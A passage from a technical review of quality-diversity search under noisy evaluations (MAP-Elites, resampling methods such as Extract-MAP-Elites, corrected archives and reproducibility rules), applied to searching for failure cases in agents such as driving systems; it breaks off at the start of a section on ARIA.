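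MAP-Elites never reruns an elite, so a lucky score stays on record. After 100 equally severe test cases have competed, the next one has a 1 in 101 chance of beating the record. If the record is 2.5 standard deviations above their true severity, even a test case that is truly one standard deviation more severe would beat it in only about 7% of single runs, so the search would usually discard that case. Flageat and colleagues note in the Extract-QD paper that only ever luckier candidates can displace these elites, so the recorded scores climb to unrealistic values.

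The same rule favors erratic test cases. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) notes that a candidate with a low average and a high variance can beat one with a higher average and a low variance. For example, suppose one test case reliably lowers the agent's reward by 10 points, and another lowers it by 8 points on average with a standard deviation of 3. A single run of the second lowers the reward by more than 10 points about 25% of the time. If mutation produces ten near-copies of it, the chance that at least one takes the cell is about 95%. The archive then holds a test case that is milder on average and harder to reproduce than the one it replaced.

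A longer search can produce a worse archive when evaluations are noisy. In *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019) ran MAP-Elites on a mathematical test function with noise in both fitness and descriptor, and refiled the elites by their true values as the search went on. In the refiled archive, the number of filled cells and the total quality both fell over time as unstable candidates took over. They also ran a single experiment on a simulated walking task, where the decline was apparent only when each candidate was evaluated once. The scores recorded in the original archive keep rising during the decline, so an engineer would need many extra reruns to notice it and stop the search in time.

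### Inflated coverage and displaced entries

Coverage counts every occupied cell, even when the test case in it belongs elsewhere. With $s = 0.25$ on one axis, about 20% of runs land outside their own cell, half of them on each side. If no test case truly belongs in a cell, but 20 test cases from the neighboring cell are run, the chance that at least one lands in it is about 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).

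Engebraaten and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They searched for controllers for a swarm of simulated drones and filed them in a grid of 10,000 cells. The grid's three axes described how well the drones explored an area, maintained a radio network and located a transmitter. The researchers then reran every archived controller 100 times and refiled it by its average descriptor.

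| Runs per controller during the search | Cells filled | Cells filled after refiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (24%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40%) |

The single-run archive looked 50% larger than the five-run archive, but it filled slightly fewer cells after refiling. Lucky fitness scores played no part, because Engebraaten and colleagues calculated fitness directly from the controller's settings, which don't vary between runs. They suggest that noise had scattered controllers with the same average behavior over several cells, so many of the original entries were duplicates.

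Misfiled entries can also push out correctly filed ones. The Extract-QD paper gives the example of a sensor that wrongly reports a four-legged gait as three-legged. The gait is stored in the three-legged cell, and no real three-legged gait is fast enough to replace it. The same could happen in an archive of harmful answers from a language model. If a judge mislabels a very severe answer about violence as fraud even once, that answer fills the fraud cell, and milder answers that really are about fraud can't replace it.

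More accurate severity scores don't solve this problem on their own. Flageat and Cully tested a version of MAP-Elites that reran its elites to score them more accurately but left them in their original cells. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites. An elite with a truly high score blocks the cell it was wrongly placed in. Once repeated runs have removed the effect of luck, a weaker candidate that belongs there can't displace it even with a lucky run.

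### Failures that happen by chance

Some failures have little to do with the test case. Suppose an agent fails each of 10,000 test cases in 1% of runs. A search that runs each case once records about 100 failures. If an engineer reruns those 100 cases once each, only about one fails again.

The other 99 failures were real, but the test cases that produced them are no more dangerous than the 9,900 that happened to pass. A second run of all 10,000 would again record about 100 failures, nearly all in different test cases.

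A single run per test case can't distinguish this situation from one in which 100 test cases always fail and the rest never do. Both give about 100 recorded failures. Reruns separate them. If test case $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, it enters the record with probability $p_i$ and then fails again with the same probability. The share of recorded failures that recur on one rerun is therefore about

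$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The chance that a recorded failure recurs on a rerun is 1% in the first situation and 100% in the second. If 50 test cases always fail and 9,950 fail 1% of the time, the search records about 150 failures, and about 51 of them recur.

Chance failures also make an archive look varied. If 100 of them fell at random on a grid of 400 cells, they would fill about 89 cells, or 22% of the grid. A 1% failure rate across ordinary situations may well be a serious defect, but it is a property of the agent across all those situations. An engineer who thinks the archive shows 89 kinds of failure could spend a long time looking for 89 separate causes.

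### Illusory and corrected archives

Because of these errors, researchers who compare search methods in noisy tasks build a corrected archive. They rerun every entry in the original archive many times, estimate its fitness and descriptor from the new runs, and place it in an empty grid according to those estimates. If several entries end up in the same cell, they keep only the best one. They call the original archive, with the values recorded during the search, the illusory archive. When an entry moves to a different cell, they call the change drift.

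Justesen and colleagues reran each entry in their walking task 100 times, and Flageat and Cully used 50 reruns. Grillotti and colleagues used the mean of 1,024 reruns. Flageat and Cully's 2023 paper, *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, used the median of 512 reruns, and the later Extract-QD paper did the same.

Correction can move or remove entries, but it can't bring back a test case that the search discarded. If a lucky elite replaced a correctly filed test case and correction then moves that elite to another cell, it may leave a gap where the search had found a real failure. Corrected coverage therefore measures what survived the search, which may be less than what the search found.

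The corrected position is also only an estimate. With Gaussian noise, the median of $N$ runs has a standard deviation of about $1.25\,s/\sqrt{N}$, so 512 reruns reduce the noise by a factor of about 18. If the original noise is one cell width, the misfiling formula then gives a 91% chance of landing in the right cell on two axes. If it is ten cell widths, the chance is only about 33%. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) includes a task with noise that large, with a standard deviation above 0.1 on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Most entries in a corrected archive for that task would still be in the wrong cell.

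More reruns would help, but they take a lot of simulation time. For 1,000 driving scenarios that take 30 seconds each, 512 reruns per scenario already take about 178 days on one machine. Flageat and Cully found 512 a reasonable compromise for their controller tasks, which run much faster than a detailed driving simulation.

### Why the median, and what it assumes

Flageat and Cully chose the median over the mean based on Doerr and Sutton (2019), *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*. One extreme run can shift the mean by any amount, but the median depends only on the middle of the sorted results. Bian, Qian and Yu (2019), in *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization*, measure this robustness by the breakdown point, the share of results that must go wrong before the estimate's error can grow without limit. The breakdown point is close to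 0 for the mean and 50% for the median.

Doerr and Sutton proved that, under a certain condition on the noise, a small number of reruns is enough to recover the true, noise-free fitness score with high probability, and that this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem size. For whole-number scores, the condition is that noise raises the score by half a point or more in clearly less than half of runs, and lowers it by that much in clearly less than half. The median of enough runs then falls within half a point of the true score. The proof assumes that a true score exists.

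Bian and colleagues also proved that the median fails and the mean works in another case. They advise against using the median when the median of the noisy score doesn't rise with the true score. This can easily happen in failure search. Suppose one test case causes a crash in 10% of runs and another causes an equally bad crash in 40%. The second is four times as dangerous on average, but both have the same median severity as a harmless run.

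The median has a clear advantage when a rare result is only a disturbance. In another benchmark task, Flageat and colleagues gave the descriptor two modes, or separate values around which runs cluster. Most runs landed near the robot arm's true position, and a few landed far away. MAP-Elites did worse when it averaged 30 runs per candidate than when it used a single run.

For example, if 5% of runs land 60 cells away from the main mode, a single run is badly wrong 5% of the time. In a set of 30 runs, there is a 79% chance that at least one lands that far away, and each one that does shifts the average by two cells. The median of the same 30 runs stays near the main mode unless about half of them land far away. However, the median ignores the rare mode, which in a failure archive may be the failure itself.

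### Correcting scenario S

Scenario S, the invented cut-in that ends in a collision in 30% of runs, shows what this can mean for a failure archive. The figures below come from reasoning about that example, not from an experiment. In 512 reruns, one would expect about 358 runs without a collision, 77 slow collisions at about 4 m/s and 77 fast ones at about 12 m/s. Where S goes then depends on how the engineer summarizes these results:

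| Summary of the reruns | Impact speed | Cell for S | Runs of S that end in that cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over collisions | 8 m/s | 7 to 9 m/s | none |
| Mean over all runs, no collision counted as 0 | 2.4 m/s | 1 to 3 m/s | none |
| Median over collisions | usually about 4 or about 12 m/s | slow or fast cell, by chance | 15% |
| Median over all runs | no collision | none | not applicable |

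With either mean, the measure Grillotti and colleagues used would at least reveal the problem, because the share of reruns that land in the assigned cell would be zero.

The median over collisions usually puts S in one of the two real cells, but which one is close to a coin toss, because it depends on whether slow or fast collisions are the majority among the roughly 154. Two engineers who correct the same archive could file S in different cells, and in about 3% of cases an exact tie would still put it at 8 m/s.

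Taking the median over all runs removes S from the failure archive. More reruns make this more certain, because the median shows no collision whenever fewer than half of the runs contain one. With 512 reruns, even a test case that collides in 45% of runs would be removed about 99% of the time. The median also treats S the same as a test case that fails 1% of the time, although in 512 reruns S would collide about 154 times and the other test case about five times.

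A robot's user may well want the correction to drop a gait that works in only 30% of runs, but a crash in 30% of cut-ins is a serious failure. If the original search filed S in the slow cell, that entry was accurate for that run, and about 15% of fresh runs would end in the same cell. Here the illusory archive describes the agent better than the corrected one, so a correction designed for controllers can erase real failures. A rule suited to failures would enter S in both the slow and the fast cell and give each entry a recurrence rate, the share of fresh runs in which that failure happens again.

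## Resampling methods: how to spend repeated runs

Correction after the search can't recover discarded test cases, so several algorithms rerun candidates during the search. They differ mainly in which candidates they rerun and how often.

### Comparing methods at an equal number of runs

MAP-Elites processes new candidates in batches called generations. A method that runs 1,024 candidates 32 times each needs 32,768 runs per generation. After 100 generations it may well have a better archive than plain MAP-Elites, but it has used 32 times as much simulator time. Stopping both methods after the same total number of runs would remove that advantage, but the method that uses fewer runs per generation would get more generations to build on earlier finds. Both the total and the number of generations match if the methods get the same number of runs per generation, which Flageat and colleagues call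 the sampling size in the Extract-QD paper.

A sampling size of 1,024 allows, for example:

- 1,024 new candidates with one run each,
- 32 new candidates with 32 runs each, or
- 768 new candidates with one run each, plus 256 reruns of candidates already in the archive.

The misfiling formula from the previous section can be used to compare the first two options. Suppose the noise on each of two descriptor axes is as wide as a cell. A single run then lands in the right cell about 14% of the time, so 1,024 single runs file about 139 candidates correctly. Averaging 32 runs per candidate divides the noise by √32, or about 5.7, and raises the share to 74%, or about 24 of 32 candidates. Single runs therefore file nearly six times as many candidates correctly, but they also put about 885 in the wrong cells, and the search has no way to identify which ones. The third option misfiles new candidates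 as often as the first, but its reruns provide a chance to find and move them later.

### Fixed sampling

The simplest method runs every new candidate $N$ times, averages the fitness and descriptor values, and files the candidate by those averages. It never reruns a candidate after that. The Extract-QD paper uses $N = 32$, and some earlier robotics studies used 100. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a paper on agents that keep learning new tasks, still uses this method. It runs each of 1,000 candidates for 50 episodes before filing it, for a total of 50,000 episodes.

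Fixed sampling is easy to program, and all its runs can go in parallel because none depends on another's result. But it gives a hopeless candidate as many runs as a promising one, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Lucky elites still occur, though their scores are less inflated. For the winner among 100 equally good candidates, 32 runs each reduce the excess in the score from about 2.5 standard deviations of a single run to about 0.44, and no later rerun corrects the remaining excess. Justesen and colleagues add that users usually have to find a suitable $N$ by trial and error.

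Doerr and Sutton proved that in two standard noisy settings, a search that averages repeated runs can't solve its problem efficiently, even with more samples.

Averaging also misplaces scenario S, the invented cut-in with slow and fast collisions. Running it 32 times produces about ten collisions. With exactly ten, the average impact speed falls in the slow or the fast cell only about 2% of the time.

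### Adaptive sampling

Justesen and colleagues reasoned that a search needs accurate estimates near its end but can manage with rough ones at the start. Their method spends its reruns on candidates that compete for an occupied cell:

1. Run the newcomer once and find the cell that its average descriptor points to. If the cell is empty, store the newcomer there.
2. If the cell has an occupant with a higher average score, rerun the occupant once. If it is still ahead, discard the newcomer.
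3. If the newcomer is ahead but has had fewer runs than the occupant, run the newcomer again and repeat the comparison.
4. If the newcomer is still ahead once it has had as many runs as the occupant, give it the cell.

Two further rules deal with noisy descriptors. The search discards a newcomer that loses in a cell only if more than half of its visits have been to that cell. If a rerun moves an occupant's average descriptor into another cell (drift during the search), the occupant leaves and competes there. Each cell keeps its ten best candidates so that the second-best can take over when the elite drifts away. Keeping ten worked better than keeping one, but keeping 100 brought no further gain.

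A simplified calculation shows how many runs this saves. It assumes that the descriptors don't vary, the noise in the scores is Gaussian, and the occupant's average is accurate because it has had 100 runs. A newcomer that is truly one standard deviation worse then gets about 1.25 runs on average before the search discards it. Even counting the extra rerun of the occupant, this is far fewer than the 32 runs that fixed sampling uses.

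However, the rule makes it hard for good newcomers to replace occupants. A newcomer that is truly one standard deviation better than the occupant still falls behind at some point about 20% of the time, and the search then discards it. One that never falls behind needs 100 runs to take the cell, and this number grows as occupants collect more runs. An empty cell accepts a newcomer after a single run.

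The original results for adaptive sampling were mixed. On a mathematical test function with noise only in the fitness, it reached a higher total quality than running every candidate 1, 10 or 100 times. When the descriptor was noisy too, 100 runs per candidate seemed to work best. In the single walking experiment, ten runs per candidate performed best, followed by adaptive sampling. Justesen and colleagues concluded that the growth in reruns needs better control.

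In their 2020 paper on noisy domains, Flageat and Cully repeated the method on three tasks with noise in both values. With drift allowed, it did about as well as running every candidate 50 times, and reached that level sooner. The version without drift is the one from the previous section that did worse than plain MAP-Elites.

Adaptive sampling is also slow. The number of runs a candidate needs depends on earlier results, so many runs can't start until others finish. In the Extract-QD paper's timings, adaptive sampling took several orders of magnitude longer than every other method.

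### Deep-Grid

Flageat and Cully proposed Deep-Grid, a method that runs each candidate only once. Each cell holds up to 50 candidates instead of one. To choose a parent, the search picks an occupied cell at random, then picks a candidate within it with probability proportional to fitness. It mutates a copy of the parent, runs it and adds it to the cell where that run landed. If the cell is full, the new candidate replaces a randomly chosen occupant, regardless of their fitness.

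Near-copies serve as reruns here. A correctly filed candidate's copies tend to land in the same cell and gradually fill it, while a misfiled candidate's copies tend to land elsewhere, leaving no relatives to replace it when it is removed. In a full cell of 50, any one candidate has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of surviving the next 100 arrivals, so a candidate that entered through one lucky run is unlikely to stay long.

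Deep-Grid works only if similar candidates behave similarly. Flageat and Cully state that assumption, and they lowered Deep-Grid's mutation rate from 10% to 5% so that copies would stay closer to their parents. On their three tasks, about 80% of Deep-Grid's cells were correct, compared with less than 20% for plain MAP-Elites.

The 80% applies to cells, not single candidates. To measure it, Flageat and Cully drew 50 times from the candidates in a cell, again favoring high fitness, and averaged the results. That average can be right even if each candidate is erratic. An engineer replaying a failure needs one particular test case, and the 80% doesn't show how reliably any single test case would land in its cell. All three tasks also used noise that was the same for every candidate, and they left candidate-dependent noise to future work.

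### Archive-Sampling and Extract-MAP-Elites

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) introduced Archive-Sampling, which empties the archive in each generation and reruns every entry. It adds the new results to the earlier ones, then puts the old entries back in the archive along with the new candidates. If an entry's first run scored 2.5 standard deviations too high, the expected excess in its average score is 1.25 standard deviations after one rerun and 0.25 after nine.

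The number of reruns per generation grows with the archive, reaching $C \times d$ for a full archive with $C$ cells and $d$ entries per cell. At two entries per cell, an archive of 256 cells needs 512 reruns, which is half of a sampling size of 1,024. An archive of 1,024 cells needs 2,048 reruns, twice the number available, so the method can't run.

Extract-MAP-Elites, which Flageat and colleagues introduced in the Extract-QD paper, removes this limit by fixing the share of reruns in advance. Each generation has four stages:

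1. Create new candidates from copies of elites, as in MAP-Elites, and reserve 75% of the runs for them.
2. Take a random selection of entries out of the archive for the remaining 25%. Entries further down in a cell move up to fill the gaps.
3. Run both groups together, and add each result to the candidate's list of all its results so far.
4. File both groups by the same rules, using estimates based on those lists.

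Since the selected entries have left the archive, drift needs no special rule, and an entry that belongs elsewhere goes to its new cell. Each cell keeps eight entries, ranked by fitness, and the final archive contains only the top one. An entry's chance of selection falls exponentially with its rank. If each step down halved the chance, the top entry would get about half of a cell's reruns, compared with an eighth if all eight had equal chances. This directs reruns to entries that the user may eventually see. It also covers the whole archive, whereas adaptive sampling reruns only elites that a newcomer has challenged.

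The same paper describes all these methods as settings of one general procedure, the Extract-QD framework. A designer chooses how many runs a new candidate gets, how many entries a cell holds, how to rank those entries, how to pick and mutate parents, and which entries to rerun. Changing one setting gives a new method. For instance, some related methods rank entries partly by how little their results vary.

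The following table uses the settings in the Extract-QD paper to calculate how 1,024 runs are allocated when an archive of 256 cells is full. For Extract-MAP-Elites, the paper's worked example gives each newcomer one run, but its list of settings gives each newcomer two. The table uses two, so the 768 runs for newcomers cover 384 of them.

| Method | Runs per newcomer | Entries per cell | Newcomers per generation | Reruns per generation |
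|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Fixed sampling | 32 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Adaptive sampling | 1 or more | 8 | varies | varies |
| Deep-Grid | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Archive-Sampling | 2 | 2 | 256 | 512 |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | 2 | 8 | 384 | 256 |

### The 2025 comparison

Flageat and colleagues compared the six methods at this sampling size, with ten replications per task. Arm is a robot arm with eight joints, and its descriptor is the point it reaches. They ran this task twice, once with noise only in the fitness and once only in the descriptor. Hexapod is a six-legged robot with noise in both the fitness and the descriptor, and its descriptor is where it ends up. Walker has two legs and Ant has four. Small neural networks control both, and the only randomness is in the joints' starting positions and velocities. The Arm and Walker archives had 256 cells, and the Hexapod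 and Ant archives had 1,024.

The measure was the corrected QD-score, which is the QD-score of the corrected archive.

| Method | Where it did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | nowhere | among the worst on every task |
| Fixed sampling | tasks with descriptor noise | complex control, especially Ant |
| Adaptive sampling | Arm | tasks with more parameters to search |
| Deep-Grid | tasks with little descriptor noise | Arm with descriptor noise, Ant |
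| Archive-Sampling | among the best on Arm and Walker | couldn't run on Hexapod or Ant |
| Extract-MAP-Elites | level with the best on every task, ahead of all others on Ant | none of these tasks |

On Walker and on Arm with descriptor noise, the elites in the final archive had also been run more times under Extract-MAP-Elites than under Archive-Sampling, even though Extract-MAP-Elites reserves fewer runs for reruns. This seems to be because Extract-MAP-Elites mainly reruns the top entries.

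The evidence is clearest against plain MAP-Elites, which was a poor choice throughout. The evidence that Extract-MAP-Elites is better than the next-best method is weaker, because it beat every other method only on Ant. Elsewhere it was level with the best, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in ten replications. Its inventors also ran the comparison, although they took the other methods' settings from earlier studies. Still, it is the safest default of the six, because each of the others did badly on at least one task or couldn't run on it.

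### Mutation guided by gradients

The way a search creates new candidates also affects how reproducible they are. PGA-MAP-Elites, a variant for neural-network controllers, records individual steps from past runs and uses them to train critic networks, which estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state. The search creates about half of the new candidates by adjusting a parent's network along the policy gradient, the direction that raises this estimate, and the rest by ordinary random mutation.

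Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, measured the effect on four simulated walking robots, whose controllers had about 19,000 to 21,000 parameters. They refiled each archive by the average of 50 fresh runs and calculated the share of the recorded QD-score that vanished:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{QD}_{\text{recorded}} - \text{QD}_{\text{corrected}}}{\text{QD}_{\text{recorded}}}$$

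PGA-MAP-Elites never reruns a candidate, but it lost clearly less of its QD-score than plain MAP-Elites on three of the four robots. On HalfCheetah, it also lost less than fixed sampling with ten runs per candidate. The fitness of its best controller fell by less than 20% on every robot, and by less than 5% on two. Deep-Grid lost about as much of its QD-score as plain MAP-Elites. The controllers have so many parameters that two in the same cell may have little in common, so running one is a poor substitute for rerunning the other.

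A likely explanation is that the gradient depends on thousands of recorded steps, so one lucky run has little influence on it. During training, the method also adds small random changes to the actions that the critics learn from, which favors controllers that tolerate small deviations. When Flageat and colleagues varied the share of gradient-based mutation, the version with none lost the most, which supports this explanation. Using only gradient-based mutation kept the average loss low but gave a worse archive overall, with large differences between replications. MAP-Elites-ES had the lowest QD-score losses of all. It estimates gradients by running many slightly changed copies of a controller, but it also runs each new candidate 30 times, so its low losses can't be attributed to the gradients alone.

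An algorithm can use both gradients and reruns. In the Extract-QD paper, Flageat and colleagues gave PGA-MAP-Elites 128 runs per generation and compared it with a version that split the same 128 into 96 for new candidates and 32 for reruns. The second version had a higher corrected QD-score on all three robots tested. It also kept several entries per cell, so the gain can't be attributed to the reruns alone.

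Applying this to failure search isn't straightforward, because the gradient needs a policy that acts step by step and that it can change. The agent under test has to stay fixed, and a list of starting positions has no policy. The method could work when the test case includes an opponent with its own neural network, such as a car trained to provoke collisions. The critics would then steer the search toward opponents that cause trouble on average, which might be away from rare failures.

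### The case against heavy resampling

The usual objection to heavy resampling is that it removes useful intermediate candidates. A candidate that does something new only in some runs may still lead to a reliable one. Plain MAP-Elites can admit such a candidate after one good run and then mutate it, but fixed sampling averages that run with 31 ordinary ones and probably discards the candidate.

Fixed sampling's poor result on Ant fits this objection, and Flageat and colleagues interpret it that way. But fixed sampling also tried only 32 new candidates per generation, while plain MAP-Elites tried 1,024. That difference alone could explain poor exploration, even if no stepping stones were lost. In the 2022 study, Flageat and colleagues remark that fixed sampling with 30 runs per candidate wouldn't even fill the grid, because it would spend too long on unpromising candidates. That problem comes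 from the number of candidates tried, not their fragility. Separating the two effects would require giving both methods the same number of new candidates, even though fixed sampling would then use more runs.

The 2022 study contains another hint that noise can help a search. It repeated its experiments with fixed starting positions, which made the simulations deterministic. Results were similar on three robots, but on Ant the methods scored lower without the randomness. The study suggests that random starting positions helped the search explore. However, these scores were recorded during the search, and luck inflates such scores only when there is noise, so part of the difference may not be real.

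Both explanations imply that new candidates should get few runs and that the rest should go to entries already in the archive. Extract-MAP-Elites does this, and so does Archive-Sampling while the archive is small. Adaptive sampling was meant to do it too, but on the harder tasks it used so many runs on re-evaluation that few were left for new candidates.

### Newer ways to choose what to rerun

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply these ideas to noise from language models in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, where they search for varied programs and stories by evolving the numbers that steer a model's output. Following the Extract-QD paper, they keep three evaluations per archive entry, compare entries by median fitness, and reevaluate 10% of the elites in each generation.

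Guo and colleagues' method had a 41% higher QD-score than an earlier one on a set of programming problems, but the experiments don't show whether the reruns contributed, because they tested versions without several other parts of the method but never one without reruns. They also reported only 590 model calls for 500 evaluations, which leaves little room for rerunning entries with fresh answers.

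For a pass-or-fail score, the median of three runs is a majority vote. In failure search, this vote would record a failure for scenario S only about 22% of the time, although 30% of runs of S end in a collision.

Two other papers from 2026 use statistical confidence to allocate reruns when searching for a single best solution. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) compares candidates with a statistical test and treats them as tied if the difference could be due to noise. When many candidates tie with the leader, it increases the number of runs. In one of its examples, 30 runs per candidate leave most pairs tied, and the search picks the wrong winner.

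*A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints* (2026) reserves extra runs for "contenders", candidates that could still be the best but have uncertain scores. It builds on optimal computing budget allocation, a framework it describes as giving each alternative runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results.

That rule would suit failure search quite well. For a pass-or-fail outcome with failure probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A test case that always fails has a standard deviation of zero and needs hardly any reruns. Scenario S, which fails 30% of the time, would get about 4.6 times as many reruns as a test case that fails 1% of the time. An archive complicates this because test cases are compared separately within each cell, and a test case near an edge may need comparing in two cells at once. With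 a thousand cells, even a few reruns for each test case being compared could use up all the available runs.

### When each run is a slow simulation

The robot studies relied on runs that took little computing time. Flageat and Cully report that five million runs of their six-legged robot took 50 hours on 32 processors, or a little over one processor-second per run. If a driving scenario takes 30 seconds, five million runs would take 32 machines about 54 days, and one generation of 1,024 runs would take one machine eight and a half hours.

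A search for failures in a driving agent may therefore have only a few thousand runs in total. With 5,000 runs, the number Mazouni and colleagues used for Lunar Lander, fixed sampling at 32 runs per test case could try only 156 test cases. Reserving a quarter of the runs for reruns would leave enough to run 3,750 test cases once each. None of the comparisons above covers searches this small, so the best share to reserve for reruns is unknown.

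Failure search can save runs by repeating only the failures, because most test cases usually pass and never enter the archive. If 5% of 5,000 test cases fail, rerunning each failure nine times takes 2,250 runs, while rerunning every test case nine times would take 45,000. Rerunning only the failures misses any test case that passes on its first run, which scenario S does 70% of the time. Mutation makes up for some of this, because if the search tries ten near-copies of S, the probability that at least one collides is about 97%.

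Flageat and Cully recommend methods such as Deep-Grid when evaluations are slow and average performance matters, and rerunning methods when evaluations are quick and a single solution has to work. Failure search can fall between the two, because runs can be slow and engineers need individual test cases they can replay. Deep-Grid also assumes that a near-copy of a test case can substitute for a rerun, which is doubtful here. Near the edge of failure, moving the other car by a few centimeters may turn a crash into a near miss. Deep-Grid's random replacement would also eventually discard a severe failure along with the lucky ones. An engineer can avoid that loss by saving every failed test case outside the archive, since storing a test case takes few resources compared with running one.

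Adaptive sampling might do better than its timings suggest, because Flageat and colleagues used software designed to run huge batches in parallel, which a step-by-step method can't exploit. Such a method wastes less parallel capacity if each machine can run only one driving scenario at a time. Running fewer simulations at once can also reduce the noise, as the CARLA measurements under heavy load showed.

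All these methods reduce an entry's runs to one score and one position, so the search itself can drop scenario S, as correction by the median did. If the search reruns S twice after a recorded collision, there is a 49% chance that neither rerun ends in a collision. In that case, a median that counts safe runs as zero severity makes S look harmless. Keeping the cell and severity of every run would preserve the recorded collision and take no extra simulator time.

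## Selecting for reproducibility, and the risk of losing rare failures

Resampling improves a search's estimates of each candidate's average fitness and descriptor. Some methods also prefer candidates whose results vary less between runs. This preference makes sense for a robot's gait, but it can remove the most dangerous entries from a failure archive.

### Equal averages, different spreads

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary breakfast robot. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. Another cooks a plainer breakfast every day. Most people would want the second, but both have the same average score, so even a perfect estimate of the average can't distinguish them.

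Reproducibility is how closely a candidate's results agree from run to run. Fitness variance, the average squared distance of the fitness from its mean, measures one part of it. Descriptor variance is the same measure for the descriptor, usually summed over the axes. Most research on quality-diversity search focuses on the descriptor, because people choose an entry by its cell and expect it to behave as that cell describes.

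Flageat and Cully combine the descriptor variances into a Reproducibility-Score for a whole archive. They rerun each entry 512 times, compute its variance $V_i$, and divide by the largest variance observed in that cell:

$$R = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \left(1 - \frac{V_i}{V^{\max}_{\text{cell}_i}}\right)$$

An entry with a quarter of the largest variance adds 0.75 to the score, and the entry with the largest variance adds nothing. Since the score is a sum, it also rises with the number of entries. Fixed sampling scored about as low as plain MAP-Elites on the two walking tasks, and Flageat and Cully think this was because the entries it found were more reproducible but fewer in number.

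A search can select for reproducibility only if candidates differ in it. In the Arm and Hexapod tasks, the noise is the same for every candidate, so selection cannot improve reproducibility. In the Walker and Ant tasks, some controllers handle varying starting positions better than others. For instance, a hopping robot may fall if the wrong leg starts too high, while one that uses both legs equally is less affected.

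Failure search is usually like the walking tasks, since the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, $p(1-p)$, depends on the failure probability $p$. But a test case that fails in 10% of runs has the same variance as one that fails in 90%, so low variance alone doesn't mean that a failure recurs reliably.

Variance is also misleading when results form clusters. In scenario S, the invented cut-in, collisions happen at about 4 or 12 m/s with equal probability, so the variance is 16 and two cells each receive 50% of the collisions. If another test case's impact speeds were spread evenly from 4 to 12 m/s, its variance would be only 5.3, even though no cell would receive more than 25% of its collisions.

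Measures that resist outliers have the opposite problem, because rare failures barely affect them. Flageat, Lim and Cully recommend the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the results from their median, and rank policies by subtracting a multiple of it from the average score. In their breakfast example, the burned eggs make up less than half of the results. If the good breakfasts all score about the same, the deviation is therefore close to zero for both robots, and the two policies would still tie.

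### Rules for choosing between fitness and reproducibility

In the Extract-QD paper, Flageat and colleagues distinguish two cases. When candidates perform about equally well, the search can prefer the more reproducible one. But when the fitter candidate is less reproducible, as with a fast gait that often ends in a fall, the user has to decide how much fitness to give up for reproducibility.

Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, compared several rules for this. In their experiments, a candidate's fitness $f$ is its average over repeated runs, and its reproducibility $r$ is the standard deviation of its descriptor with a minus sign, so higher is better. The user states the preference with two numbers: a gain of $\delta_r$ in reproducibility makes up for a loss of $\delta_f$ in fitness. The rules for a newcomer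 that competes with an occupant are:

- **Reproducibility only:** keep whichever has the higher $r$ and ignore fitness.
- **Improvement in both:** replace the occupant only if the newcomer is at least as good on $f$ and on $r$. An earlier method called ME-LS does this.
- **Weighted sum:** keep whichever has the higher $f + (\delta_f/\delta_r)\,r$.
- **Delta comparison:** accept an improvement in both, but also accept a newcomer whose fitness is at least $\delta_f$ higher, or one whose reproducibility is at least $\delta_r$ higher and whose fitness is at most $\delta_f$ lower.
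- **Pareto front:** keep every candidate that no other candidate in the cell beats on both measures, and let the user choose after the search.

Suppose the occupant has $f = 100$ and $r = -5$, the newcomer has $f = 95$ and $r = -2$, and the user has set $\delta_f = 10$ and $\delta_r = 2$. Requiring improvement in both values keeps the occupant, because the newcomer is less fit, while a Pareto front keeps both solutions. The newcomer replaces the occupant under the weighted sum, where it scores 85 to the occupant's 75, and also under the delta comparison and the reproducibility-only rule.

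### What the 2024 comparison found

Flageat and colleagues gave every method 16,384 runs per generation and repeated each experiment ten times. On Walker, the methods that used the stated preference or a Pareto front had higher corrected QD-scores than all earlier methods. This was surprising because they were designed to enforce a preference, not to find better archives. Flageat and colleagues suggest that these methods keep useful intermediate candidates that a search for fitness alone discards.

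They also report a gain on Hexapod, but the evidence there is weak for every method except the Pareto front. The gain is also hard to attribute to selection for reproducibility, because Flageat and Cully had described all candidates on that task as equally reproducible. Keeping more candidates per cell might explain the Pareto front's advantage.

On Ant, the methods that ran every new candidate 32 times stagnated with small archives. The weighted sum did better than earlier methods when combined with Archive-Sampling, which reruns entries already in the archive. The delta comparison with Archive-Sampling seemed to succeed in only some of the ten replications.

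Artificial tasks with known answers showed the differences between the rules more clearly. In two of them, the highest fitness came with very low reproducibility. The new methods reached or avoided this peak depending on the numbers the user set. The rule that required improvement in both fitness and reproducibility always stopped short of it, as did the rule that considered only reproducibility, while methods that considered only fitness always reached it. In another task, the path to better candidates led through less reproducible ones, so the rule that required improvement in both got stuck.

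In failure search, a severe failure that happens only occasionally would sit on such a peak. A search that requires improvement in both severity and reproducibility would tend to stop at a milder failure that recurs more reliably.

### ARIA: making archived entries more reproducible

The rules above choose among whatever candidates the search produces. Grillotti and colleagues developed a method that changes the candidates themselves, the Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm, or ARIA. It starts from a finished archive and works as follows:

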